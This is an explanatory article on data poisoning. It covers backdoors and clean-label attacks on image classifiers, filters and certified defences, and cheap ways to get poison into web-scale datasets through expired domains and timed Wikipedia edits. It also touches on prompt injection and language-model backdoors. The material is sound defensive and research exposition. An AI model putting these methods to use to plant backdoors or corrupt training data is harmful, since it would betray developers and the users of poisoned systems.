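# Data poisoning: attacks on what AI systems learn from and look up, and the defences against them

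## How data can be used to corrupt a model

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data from which an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns, or of the documents it looks up when it answers. An attacker adds, alters or removes items so that the system makes errors that suit the attacker, who may never have had access to the system. In the earliest known case, in 2006, security researchers fed fake network traffic to a program that was learning to recognise computer worms, so that it learned the wrong signs of a worm. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers, models of medical and financial records, and the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants.

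Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2 E2025. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage of a model's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

### Fitting a model to data

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters (also called weights in a neural network). A simple spam filter may have a few thousand parameters, while a large language model has billions. Training sets their values.

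Take a classifier for photographs of road signs. It begins with arbitrary parameters, receives a labelled photograph and produces a guess. A loss function turns the gap between guess and label into a number, small for a good guess and large for a bad one. The training algorithm then shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes through the whole collection in this way, usually many times. Write $z_1, \dots, z_n$ for the training examples, $\theta$ for the parameters and $\ell(\theta; z_i)$ for the loss on example $i$. Training looks for

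$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; z_i),$$

the setting with the smallest total loss. Statisticians call a single best setting of this kind a point estimate, and a model that relies on one is a point-estimate model. Nearly all AI systems in everyday use belong to this type.

Bayesian inference keeps a whole probability distribution over settings instead of choosing one. It starts from a prior, $p(\theta)$, which states how plausible each setting is before any data arrive. Each example then has a likelihood, $p(z_i \mid \theta)$: how probable that example would be if $\theta$ were the right setting. If the examples are independent of one another once $\theta$ is fixed, the distribution after seeing all the data, the posterior, is

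$$p(\theta \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) \;\propto\; p(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i \mid \theta),$$

where $\propto$ means "proportional to": a constant rescales the right-hand side so that the probabilities add up to one. To make a prediction, the model averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by the posterior. A Bayesian neural network does this, in practice approximately, for the weights of a neural network. Where settings that fit the data about equally well disagree over a new input, the average comes out less confident.

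The two recipes are closer than they look. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum,

$$\log p(\theta \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) = \text{constant} + \log p(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(z_i \mid \theta),$$

and many common loss functions are simply $-\log p(z_i \mid \theta)$, which makes this the same sum as before with the sign reversed and a prior added. Every training example contributes a term to either formula, and neither has a place for who supplied the example. How far a false one moves each kind of model is a matter for experiment.

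### Where outsiders' data gets in

No developer could personally collect all the text needed to train a language model, as one could in principle take every photograph for a road-sign dataset. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous amount of text. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need about 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. Developers therefore scrape the web, so anyone who can publish a page, or buy a lapsed domain that a dataset still links to, has some chance of getting text into the training data.

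Post-training turns the result into an assistant or agent, with far less data and more care. NIST's worked example is the pipeline for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT:

- People write ideal answers to sample requests, and the model trains on them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
- People compare alternative answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they prefer.
- The language model then practises on further prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

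The people who write answers or compare them may be numerous and far away, and researchers have shown poisoning attacks through both kinds of contribution. Many developers also fine-tune on datasets they did not make. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts more than 100,000 public datasets, according to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025). Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft warn in *Trained to betray* (2026) that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

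Outside data can also reach a model after training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document collection or the web for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input alongside the question. Someone who plants a document in the collection can affect answers as soon as the search finds it, without changing the model's parameters.

Despite these openings, Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning of the training process hard to carry out in the real world, and their documented cases all involve systems that kept learning after release. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, within 24 hours of its launch, and it went offline immediately. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails meant to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. On VirusTotal, a service that pools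 malware samples, someone submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family until the system misclassified it. These attackers could observe the released system and adjust what they fed it. An attacker who targets the pretraining of a future language model has to act much further in advance, mostly without seeing how the model responds.

### Poisoning, evasion and prompt injection

An evasion attack alters an input to the finished model and leaves the training data alone. For instance, researchers have put black and white stickers on a road sign and caused a classifier trained on clean photographs to misread it. The error goes away when the stickers are removed. Poisoned training data corrupts the model's parameters, so the fault stays with the model and every copy of it. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning training sets, also stresses this difference.

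Prompt injection works because language models receive both their instructions and the material they work on through the same channel, as text. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page or an email, and a model that reads the page or email on a user's behalf may follow the instruction. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from prompt injection by the user.

Sources differ on whether corrupting the documents a model retrieves counts as data poisoning. NIST reserves the term for training data and classes corrupted retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) collections under indirect prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, also includes embedding data, the numerical form in which many retrieval systems store their text. The wider usage seems better here. A planted passage that merely states a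 falsehood contains no instruction, so "injection" describes it badly, and whoever writes a false web page may not know or care whether a model will meet it in training or in a search. The two mechanisms still need to be distinguished, because deleting the page fixes a retrieval system but doesn't undo what a model has already learned by training on it.

In model poisoning, the attacker controls the training procedure or the parameters and gives the victim a finished model. Fendley and colleagues complain that researchers use "poisoning" to mean both this and data poisoning. An attacker who runs the training can do things that an attacker who only supplies data cannot, such as rewriting the loss function, so results for model poisoning are weak evidence of how easy data poisoning would be.

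### What the attacker is after

Some attacks aim to make a model less accurate overall. NIST calls these availability attacks, because a model that makes errors on all kinds of inputs is no longer available for its purpose. The crudest method is label flipping, or giving training examples the wrong labels. It may require mislabelling a large share of the training data, and it tends to be noticed because the model's scores fall on ordinary tests.

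A targeted attack changes the model's output on one or a few chosen inputs without affecting the rest, as in the VirusTotal case. This is easy for an attacker who controls the labels, so researchers mostly study the harder clean-label version, in which each poisoned example has a label a human would accept and the corruption lies in small changes to the content. Vassilev and colleagues consider targeted poisoning notoriously difficult to defend against.

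A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In images, the trigger may be a small patch of pixels. The model learns to associate it with the attacker's chosen output and otherwise works normally. In NIST's account of conventional classifiers, backdoors are the only attacks that require control of both the training data and the later input, because somebody has to insert the trigger. Attackers may not need to control the input to a language model, since Fendley and colleagues describe attacks triggered by a subject or a person's name, which ordinary users will supply themselves. The planted behaviour can also be spread across many answers, such as a political slant in summaries, so that no single answer is plainly an error.

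Sources classify these attacks differently. NIST lists targeted and backdoor attacks as separate violations of integrity, *Securing AI Systems* (2025) treats backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning, and OWASP counts all poisoning as an attack on integrity. These differences matter less than how easy each attack is to notice. An owner who watches accuracy on ordinary tests will usually notice general damage, but may see no sign of a targeted or backdoor attack.

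### What a threat model has to state

"This model can be poisoned" means little until somebody specifies the attacker. Security researchers call that specification a threat model.

Any description of a poisoning attack has to cover what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the training data and the model's design and settings, while a black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most send the model queries. A grey-box attacker knows something in between. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) gives the realistic example of an attacker who has a copy of a pretrained model but cannot see the data a company will use to fine-tune it. Researchers make white-box assumptions, which greatly favour the attacker, to test the worst case, including an attacker who knows which defence is in place. A defence that works under these assumptions has passed a hard test, but an attack that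 succeeds only under them is weaker evidence of danger. Fendley and colleagues point out that many data-poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, which an outsider often would not.

A threat model must also specify how much data the attacker controls and what they can do with it. Someone who publishes web pages can add items but cannot change anybody else's. A hired labeller might be able to change only labels, while an intruder in the storage system could add, edit and delete items. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) defines, for a dataset $D$, the set $\mathcal{T}(D)$ of all datasets into which the attacker could turn it. One version lets the attacker change the content of examples within a bound $\epsilon$ and their labels within a bound $\nu$. Setting $\nu = 0$ gives clean-label attacks, and $\epsilon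 = 0$ gives label flipping. A stronger attacker may replace whole examples. A certified defence offers a proof that a given prediction stays the same for every dataset in such a set, typically all those that differ from the original in no more than a stated number of items, but the proof does not cover attackers who can produce datasets outside the set.

Fendley and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on poisoning language models and found that almost all the work concerns inserting or substituting material, rather than deleting it. Results are hard to compare across papers. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) cites a benchmark study in which the same attacks performed very differently when the training protocol, model architecture or dataset changed.

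### How researchers measure an attack

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Following Fendley and colleagues, take $m$ test inputs $x_j$ that should set off the planted behaviour, with correct answers $y_j$, and let $M$ be the poisoned model. A success function $F$ returns 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it did not, so that

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} F\big(y_j, M(x_j)\big).$$

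The measured success rate depends on $F$. If the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, $F$ is 1 only for that answer. If any wrong answer will do, ordinary mistakes also count as successes, so an unpoisoned classifier that misreads a tenth of all photographs would score about 10%. The success rate therefore needs to be compared with that of a clean model.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. A Chinese-language news report, 凤凰网's *新研究发现AI模型规模越大越易被预训练数据投毒，干净数据后训练难清除后门* (2026), describes an experiment in which researchers drew 32 outputs for each test prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the attacker's command. By that rule, a model with an 8% chance of producing the command in each independent run would score about 93%, since $1 - 0.92^{32} \approx 0.93$. The higher figure may be the right one for an attacker who can try repeatedly,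 but the risk in a single run would still be 8%.

Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers a model gives on inputs the attacker has not altered. A successful backdoor leaves it almost unchanged, so papers report it alongside the attack success rate. For models that write text, researchers use another measure of normal performance, such as how well the model predicts ordinary prose.

The poisoning rate is the share of training data that is poisoned, and it is easy to confuse with the absolute amount of poisoned data. *Poison in the Well* (2025), on backdoors in image classifiers, limits its attackers to less than 0.05% of a 50,000-image dataset, which is fewer than 25 images. The same 0.05% of an 11-trillion-token pretraining corpus is 5.5 billion tokens, or roughly forty thousand novels. A larger training set dilutes the poisoned data, but this protects the model only if the attack's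 success depends on the rate. Experiments suggest that for some backdoors in language models, success depends on the absolute amount instead.

One measure of a defence is its false-positive rate, the share of clean items that a detector wrongly rejects. Even a low rate can be a serious problem when poison is rare. Suppose a corpus holds 10 million clean documents and 100 poisoned ones, and a detector catches all 100 with a false-positive rate of 1%. It also removes 100,000 clean documents, so only about one in a thousand of the documents it removes is poisoned.

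## Image classifiers with hidden triggers

Researchers first planted backdoors in deep neural networks in 2017, in classifiers of handwritten digits, road signs and faces. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how research has since spread to models that handle images and text together. The early image classifiers still matter because researchers developed most of the basic defences on them, including the only kind that comes with a proof.

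### The first backdoors

Training a large network is expensive, so many users pay a cloud company to do it or download a network that someone else has trained. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied the risk that a dishonest supplier could hand over a network with a backdoor. They wanted to know whether the supplier could put one in an ordinary network without changing the design the customer had fixed.

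The researchers started with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and added training images that carried a small mark and a false label. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. A network trained without these images misread 0.5% of the test digits, and the attack never raised the error on unmarked digits by more than 0.17 percentage points. It failed on at most 0.09% of marked digits. Some filters in the poisoned network's first layer responded specifically to the mark.

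The road-sign classifier was trained on 8,612 American images to tell stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs apart. With a small sticker as the trigger, it classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was between 87% and 90%, depending on the sticker, compared with 90% for a network trained on unpoisoned data. Gu and colleagues also put a sticker on a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The attacker could choose any sticker because the network was trained to misclassify signs bearing it, whereas in an evasion attack the attacker has to search for a sticker that happens to fool an unpoisoned network.

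The backdoor partly survived retraining. After the researchers adapted the network to Swedish signs using clean data, its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network adapted from an American one without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The paper's abstract gives a larger drop of 25%, but the researchers also had to change the network's weights directly to get it.

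BadNets is a case of model poisoning because its attacker can adjust the training settings or the weights when poisoned data alone isn't enough. The digit experiments also used a lot of poisoned data. Gu and colleagues describe 10% of the training set as a low share.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker without these advantages, who knows neither the network nor its training data and can only slip in a few images, as an insider on a data-collection team might. In a face-recognition system with about 600,000 training images, around 50 poisoned images (0.008% of the total) created a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. Five were enough if the attacker only needed the system to misidentify close variants of a single image. The trigger could also be a physical object. The system mistook people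 wearing a particular pair of reading glasses for somebody else.

### Poison with correct labels

In both studies the poisoned images had false labels, such as a stop sign labelled as a speed limit, so anyone who compared the images with their labels might have noticed. This suggested that having trustworthy people label or check the data would be a simple defence.

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) showed that this is not enough. Its clean-label attack has no trigger. The attacker picks one future image, such as a photograph of a fish, and wants the finished classifier to call it a dog. The poison is a slightly altered photograph of a dog, correctly labelled "dog".

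A network turns an image into a long list of numbers, called the image's internal representation, and the last layer draws a boundary between classes in the space of those numbers. The altered dog still looks like a dog to a person, but its representation is close to that of the chosen fish. When the network learns to classify this image as a dog, the boundary moves, and the fish ends up on the dog side. Checking the labels cannot reveal the attack, because they are correct.

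Shafahi and colleagues first tested their attack on transfer learning, in which a developer takes a pretrained network and retrains only its last layer. They used 1,800 clean photographs of dogs and fish and repeated the attack for each of 1,099 test images, using one poisoned photograph each time. Every attack succeeded, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%.

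That perfect score was partly due to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit every example exactly, including the poisoned one. The researchers say that attacks on transfer learning will not generally have a 100% success rate. When they retrained all the layers of a different network, one poisoned image failed, because the earlier layers learned to represent it as an ordinary member of its class. Using fifty poisoned images to get a bird classified as a dog worked about 60% of the time. The attacker also needed to know the pretrained network and its parameters, though not the training data.

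Later work relaxed these conditions. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) described correctly labelled poison that worked against networks the attacker had not seen. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first success with such poison against networks trained from scratch.

### Spectral signatures

Since poisoned pictures and their labels can both look fine, defenders can examine the network's internal representations instead. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) did this in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* for BadNets-type backdoors, which use mislabelled images. They reasoned that a trigger is very useful to a network in training because it predicts the label by itself. The network should therefore amplify the trigger's signal, so the representations of images with the trigger should differ from those of other images with the same label.

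Their method trains a network on the suspect data and then examines one class at a time. Write $R(x_i)$ for the representation of image $x_i$ in one of the later layers, and $\bar{R}$ for the average over the class. Let $v$ be the direction in which the representations vary most, which a standard calculation called singular value decomposition finds. Each image gets the outlier score

$$\tau_i = \big( (R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v \big)^2 ,$$

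or its squared distance from the average along that direction. The defender deletes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

Why should the direction of greatest variation point towards the poison? Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average clean and the average poisoned representation. If $\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_W$ describe the spread within the clean and the poisoned group, the spread of the mixture is

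$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

The last term adds variation only along $\Delta$. If it is large enough, $v$ points close to the direction of $\Delta$, and the poisoned images get the highest scores. Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups separate when $\|\Delta\|^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. For the proof to apply, the averages must be further apart when the poison is rarer, about 11 standard deviations at 5% poison and about 24 at 1%. This condition is sufficient, but the method may also work when the averages are closer.

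The experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The researchers added 500 poisoned images to one class of 5,000. In the eight attacks they feature, the network gave the attacker's label to between 90% and 99.9% of test images with the trigger. The filter missed at most seven of the 500 poisoned images. After retraining, the attack's success rate was at most one percentage point above the rate at which a clean network makes the same mistake. With only 250 poisoned images, the filter sometimes missed more. In one case it missed 57, although the attack's success rate still fell from 74% to 2%. The same calculation found nothing when applied to the raw pixels, because ordinary images vary too much.

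The filter also throws away a lot of good data. The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and then removes one and a half times that number from every class. With a limit of 500, the defender removes 7,500 images across the ten classes of CIFAR-10, at least 7,000 of them clean. This hardly affected accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the retrained networks scored between 92.4% and 92.7% on ordinary test images, compared with 92.67% for a network trained on the full clean set. The loss would matter more where data are scarce or rare examples are important.

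Spectral signatures are still in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models of program code, where backdoors succeeded 100% of the time with 1% of the training data poisoned.

### Attackers who know the filter

Data sanitisation, the removal of suspicious items before training, has a general weakness in that stronger attacks can defeat it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five common filters, which judged examples by measures such as their distance from the class average or how badly a trained model fitted them. None of the existing attacks they tried got past these filters, but most of those attacks had been designed without considering defences.

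Koh and colleagues then designed attacks to get past the filters. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%, and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%, even with the filters in place. They argue that anomaly detectors suit errors that arise independently, such as faulty measurements. An attacker can plan all the poisoned items together so that none of them stands out.

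These experiments favour the attacker, who knows the clean training data, the test data and the defender's whole procedure. They also used simple linear classifiers and attacks meant to reduce overall accuracy, and the five filters did not include spectral signatures. So they don't directly show that a backdoor in a deep network would escape detection.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) provided more direct evidence a year later by testing spectral signatures on a backdoor whose poisoned images had correct labels. The researchers specified which class the filter should examine and let it flag 135 images. The class contained about 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. In most trials the filter flagged none of the poisoned images, although a random selection of 135 would have included about 15. The network's representations of clean and poisoned images overlapped too much to meet the condition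 that Tran and colleagues' method requires.

How well a filter stops known attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well it will stop new ones. This is the main reason to want a certified defence, which makes no assumption about what the poison looks like.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

The best-known certified defence, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), limits the influence of each training example. It splits the training data into $k$ non-overlapping groups, trains a separate model on each group, and combines the models' predictions by vote. Poison in one group can corrupt only the model trained on that group.

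The proof depends on how the examples are assigned to groups. If a developer simply dealt them out in order, one extra image near the start would push every later image into a different group and could change every model. Levine and Feizi instead compute a number $h(t)$ from the content of each example $t$ (for images, the sum of the pixel values) and use the remainder after dividing by $k$:

$$P_i = \{\, t \in D : h(t) \equiv i \pmod{k} \,\}.$$

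An example's group now depends only on the example itself, so adding or deleting one example changes exactly one group. Training must also be repeatable, so that the same group always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi ensure this by sorting each group and fixing the random numbers used in training. The other $k-1$ models are then the same as they would have been without the attack, so one added or deleted example can change at most one vote, whatever it contains.

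Now let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$, and $n_{c'}$ the number for a rival $c'$. The most damaging thing an attacker can do with one corrupted model is to move its vote from $c$ to $c'$, which reduces the lead by two. After $r$ such moves, the count is $n_c - r$ against $n_{c'} + r$, so the winner is safe while $r$ is less than half the original lead. Ties go to the class with the lower number, which adds a small correction:

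$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor .$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the outer brackets mean rounding down. No attacker who adds or deletes at most $\rho$ examples can change this prediction.

Suppose 250 models classify a road sign. 160 vote "stop", 60 vote "speed limit", and the other 30 split among other classes. If an attacker switches 49 votes from "stop" to "speed limit", "stop" still wins by 111 to 109. Switching 50 produces a tie at 110, so the certificate is 50 if ties favour "stop" and 49 if they don't.

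The vote tolerates fewer edits than additions or deletions. Editing an image is equivalent to deleting the old version and adding a new one, which may belong to a different group, so one edit can change two votes. The same 160-to-60 result tolerates 50 additions or deletions but only 25 arbitrary edits. If the attacker can change only labels, the defender can assign groups by the image alone, so that each change again affects a single vote. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) states the general rule that the number of poisoned items a vote tolerates depends on the largest number of groups that one such item can affect.

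The defender has only the possibly poisoned dataset and cannot count votes on the clean one, but the argument works in both directions. If the models trained on the suspect data vote 160 to 60, and the attacker added or deleted no more than 49 examples, the majority vote on the clean data would have been the same, though it may still be wrong. The certificate also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, provided that the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

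### What the guarantee costs

Each model learns from only a small part of the data. With 250 groups, a CIFAR-10 model sees about 200 images, or 20 per class. Levine and Feizi's results show how much this matters. The last column gives the number of additions or deletions at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Task | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Certified additions or deletions |
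|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 44.52% | none |
| German road signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| German road signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |

A vote of $k$ models can certify a prediction against at most $k/2$ changes, so using more models raises the limit. But each model then has less data to learn from, and weaker models disagree more, which shrinks the winning class's lead. Digits are easy enough to learn from a few dozen examples, so using many models works well for them. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 made both the accuracy and the certificate worse.

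Even the better CIFAR-10 result sacrifices a lot of accuracy. The network that Tran and colleagues used scored over 92% on the same task, although part of that gap comes from its stronger design. The defence guarantees protection against only nine images in 50,000, whereas Shafahi and colleagues attacked the same dataset with 50 images, and Tran and colleagues with at least 250. The vote might still withstand those attacks, since a certificate is only a lower limit on what a defence can withstand, but the proof doesn't cover them.

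Levine and Feizi did much better against attackers who can change only labels. In this version, each model learns general features from all the images but uses only the labels from its own group. With 1,000 models, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.02%, and the certificate rose to 392 changed labels. The certificate assumes the images are trustworthy, so it does not cover correctly labelled poison, which alters the images.

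*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the certificates from voting by using each example to train several models. *Run-Off Election* (2023) added a second round of voting between the two leading classes and set a new record for certified accuracy against general poisoning. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least $n$ clean examples to learn, a dataset of $N$ examples can tolerate only on the order of $N/n$ poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, voting among models trained on separate groups of examples is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as each model learns from as few examples as possible. Better certificates would then have to come mainly from models that need less data.

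### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

The best results against an attacker who may add or change anything seem to have improved little since. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) still describes partition voting as the state of the art for general poisoning, citing the work of 2021 to 2023. Newer advances mostly concern attackers who can do less.

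Mohgaonkar and colleagues consider attacks that change only labels. The standard certificate is based on the assumption that one changed label can control a whole model, which is often far too pessimistic. They instead calculate how many changed labels each model can withstand, and find that splitting the data among many models may then be unnecessary. On CIFAR-10, the median certificate was 219 changed labels with 10 models and 173 with 1,000 models of the same kind. On MNIST, it was 356 with 12 models and 82 with 1,200. In several of their tests, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than the models' combined vote.

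Levine and Feizi had already reached 392, compared with 219 here, but they used 1,000 models of a different kind. The new result mainly shows that a defender may need far fewer models. The calculation is exact only for an idealised network with infinitely wide layers, and approximate for real ones. It works on standard image collections, whereas an exact method from 2025, which Mohgaonkar and colleagues build on, could handle only a few hundred training examples.

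*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) presents a defence against backdoor attacks that make limited changes to some training images and to the test image. The defence trains multiple models, each on a random sample of the data with random noise added to the images, and combines their predictions. When distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s, it kept a certified accuracy above 45% with 2% of the training set poisoned, whereas an earlier method gave no useful guarantee once more than 0.5% was poisoned.

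This is a real improvement on the earlier method, but the guarantee is modest. A program that ignored its training data and always answered "1" would be right about half the time, and no poison could affect it. Adding noise also helps only if the attacker makes small changes. In tests on all ten digits, without a trigger, the benefit almost disappeared when Rose and Oprea doubled the permitted size of each change. The method needed 10,000 models for the digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

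Researchers have begun to extend certificates to other kinds of system, including votes over retrieved passages. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) does so for models that write text. It distinguishes a guarantee that poison cannot change any word of an answer from a guarantee that poison cannot produce one particular harmful answer. The paper certifies the second, which is easier to give, in more than 90% of cases for outputs of 20 tokens or more, against an attacker who controls nine training examples. It also certifies an AI agent's tool calls with 0.5% of the data poisoned.

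## Getting false data into web-scale training sets

In the experiments on image classifiers, the researchers added the poison to the training data themselves. An outsider cannot do this to a large laboratory's data, and if they publish a false page instead, a scraper may never collect it. If outsiders had no other method, most of the attacks described so far would matter little in practice.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) addressed this objection in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They noted that a great many studies examine what happens after an attacker alters the training data, but assume that the attacker can alter it. They asked whether a person with little money and no inside knowledge could be sure of getting chosen material into a dataset, and found two ways to do it without breaking into anything.

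### Datasets that are lists of links

A collection of billions of images is expensive to store and distribute, and copyright and privacy problems often rule out publishing copies. Many maintainers therefore publish only a list of the images' web addresses, each paired with a caption or label. Users download the images themselves, sometimes years later.

The images behind a fixed list of web addresses can change, because whoever controls an address decides what a visitor receives. If the owner of a domain name stops paying the renewal fee, anyone can register the name and serve new images at every address in the dataset that points to it. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer who checked the dataset and the user who trains on it see different images. The attacker cannot edit the captions or add entries to the list.

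In 2022, the researchers looked for expired domains in each dataset and checked which were for sale, to find out how much of the data an attacker could reach. The last column below gives the minimum share of images an attacker could have controlled by spending $1,000 on these domains.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
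| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

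Even 0.05% of LAION-400M is about 200,000 images. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, a share that had been enough for poisoning in earlier experiments. Older datasets are generally more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M was released during the study, and $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it that same day, because some domains had already lapsed during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting links.

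Anyone who downloaded a dataset before the attacker bought the domains would have clean images, so the danger depends on how many people download it afterwards. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, served no images from them and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The fixed captions are a weak obstacle because the attacker can choose entries whose captions already suit the purpose. The researchers tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing only images from domains that could have been bought for $1,000 in total. They trained one image-and-text model on the altered copy, with 1,000 replaced images (0.00025% of the dataset) for each target. The model put the target image in the attacker's chosen class in 60% of cases. In a second test, they tried to make the safety filter of the image generator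 Stable Diffusion flag harmless pictures as unsuitable for work, and succeeded for 90% of them.

All twenty of these attacks were included in one model's training data, so poisoned examples made up as much as 0.005% of it. This is a real result at a realistic scale, but each attack affected only one picture chosen in advance, which is far from damaging the model in general.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already carried out this attack, by searching for domains that had changed hands and whose images had changed too. In CC-3M they found one such domain, owned by a speculator who used it to serve advertisements. In LAION-400M more than 170 million images had changed, too many to check one by one, so the researchers sampled a few thousand of the domains involved and found nothing malicious. This is decent evidence against large-scale abuse of these two datasets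 at that time, but the search could easily have missed a small attack.

### Snapshots of Wikipedia

An attacker using the second route needs to control a page for only a few minutes. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly. But Wikipedia forbids mass crawling of the live site, so developers train on complete copies that its operator, the Wikimedia Foundation, publishes twice a month. If a false edit is on a page when the page is copied, it stays in that copy permanently, even if a volunteer soon deletes it from the site.

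A vandal who edits at random will rarely hit that moment, but an attacker could aim for it because the copying process worked through the articles in a regular order at a steady pace. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could predict to within about an hour when the process would reach a given article. About 32% of the reversions they studied took longer than that. They call timing an edit in this way frontrunning, because the attacker gets in just ahead of the moderators.

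The researchers cautiously estimate that if an attacker made one well-timed false edit to every article in the English Wikipedia, 6.5% of the edits would end up in the snapshot. Nobody could do this in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts. But an attacker targeting a single article would have an average chance of about one in fifteen per attempt, and could try again. The researchers inferred how long vandalism survives from 18 months of editing history instead of making edits themselves, so the estimate is rougher than a live test would have given.

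Of 35 smaller Wikipedias in other languages, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. A small edition takes less time to copy, so the timing of the copying is easier to predict. Models for these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

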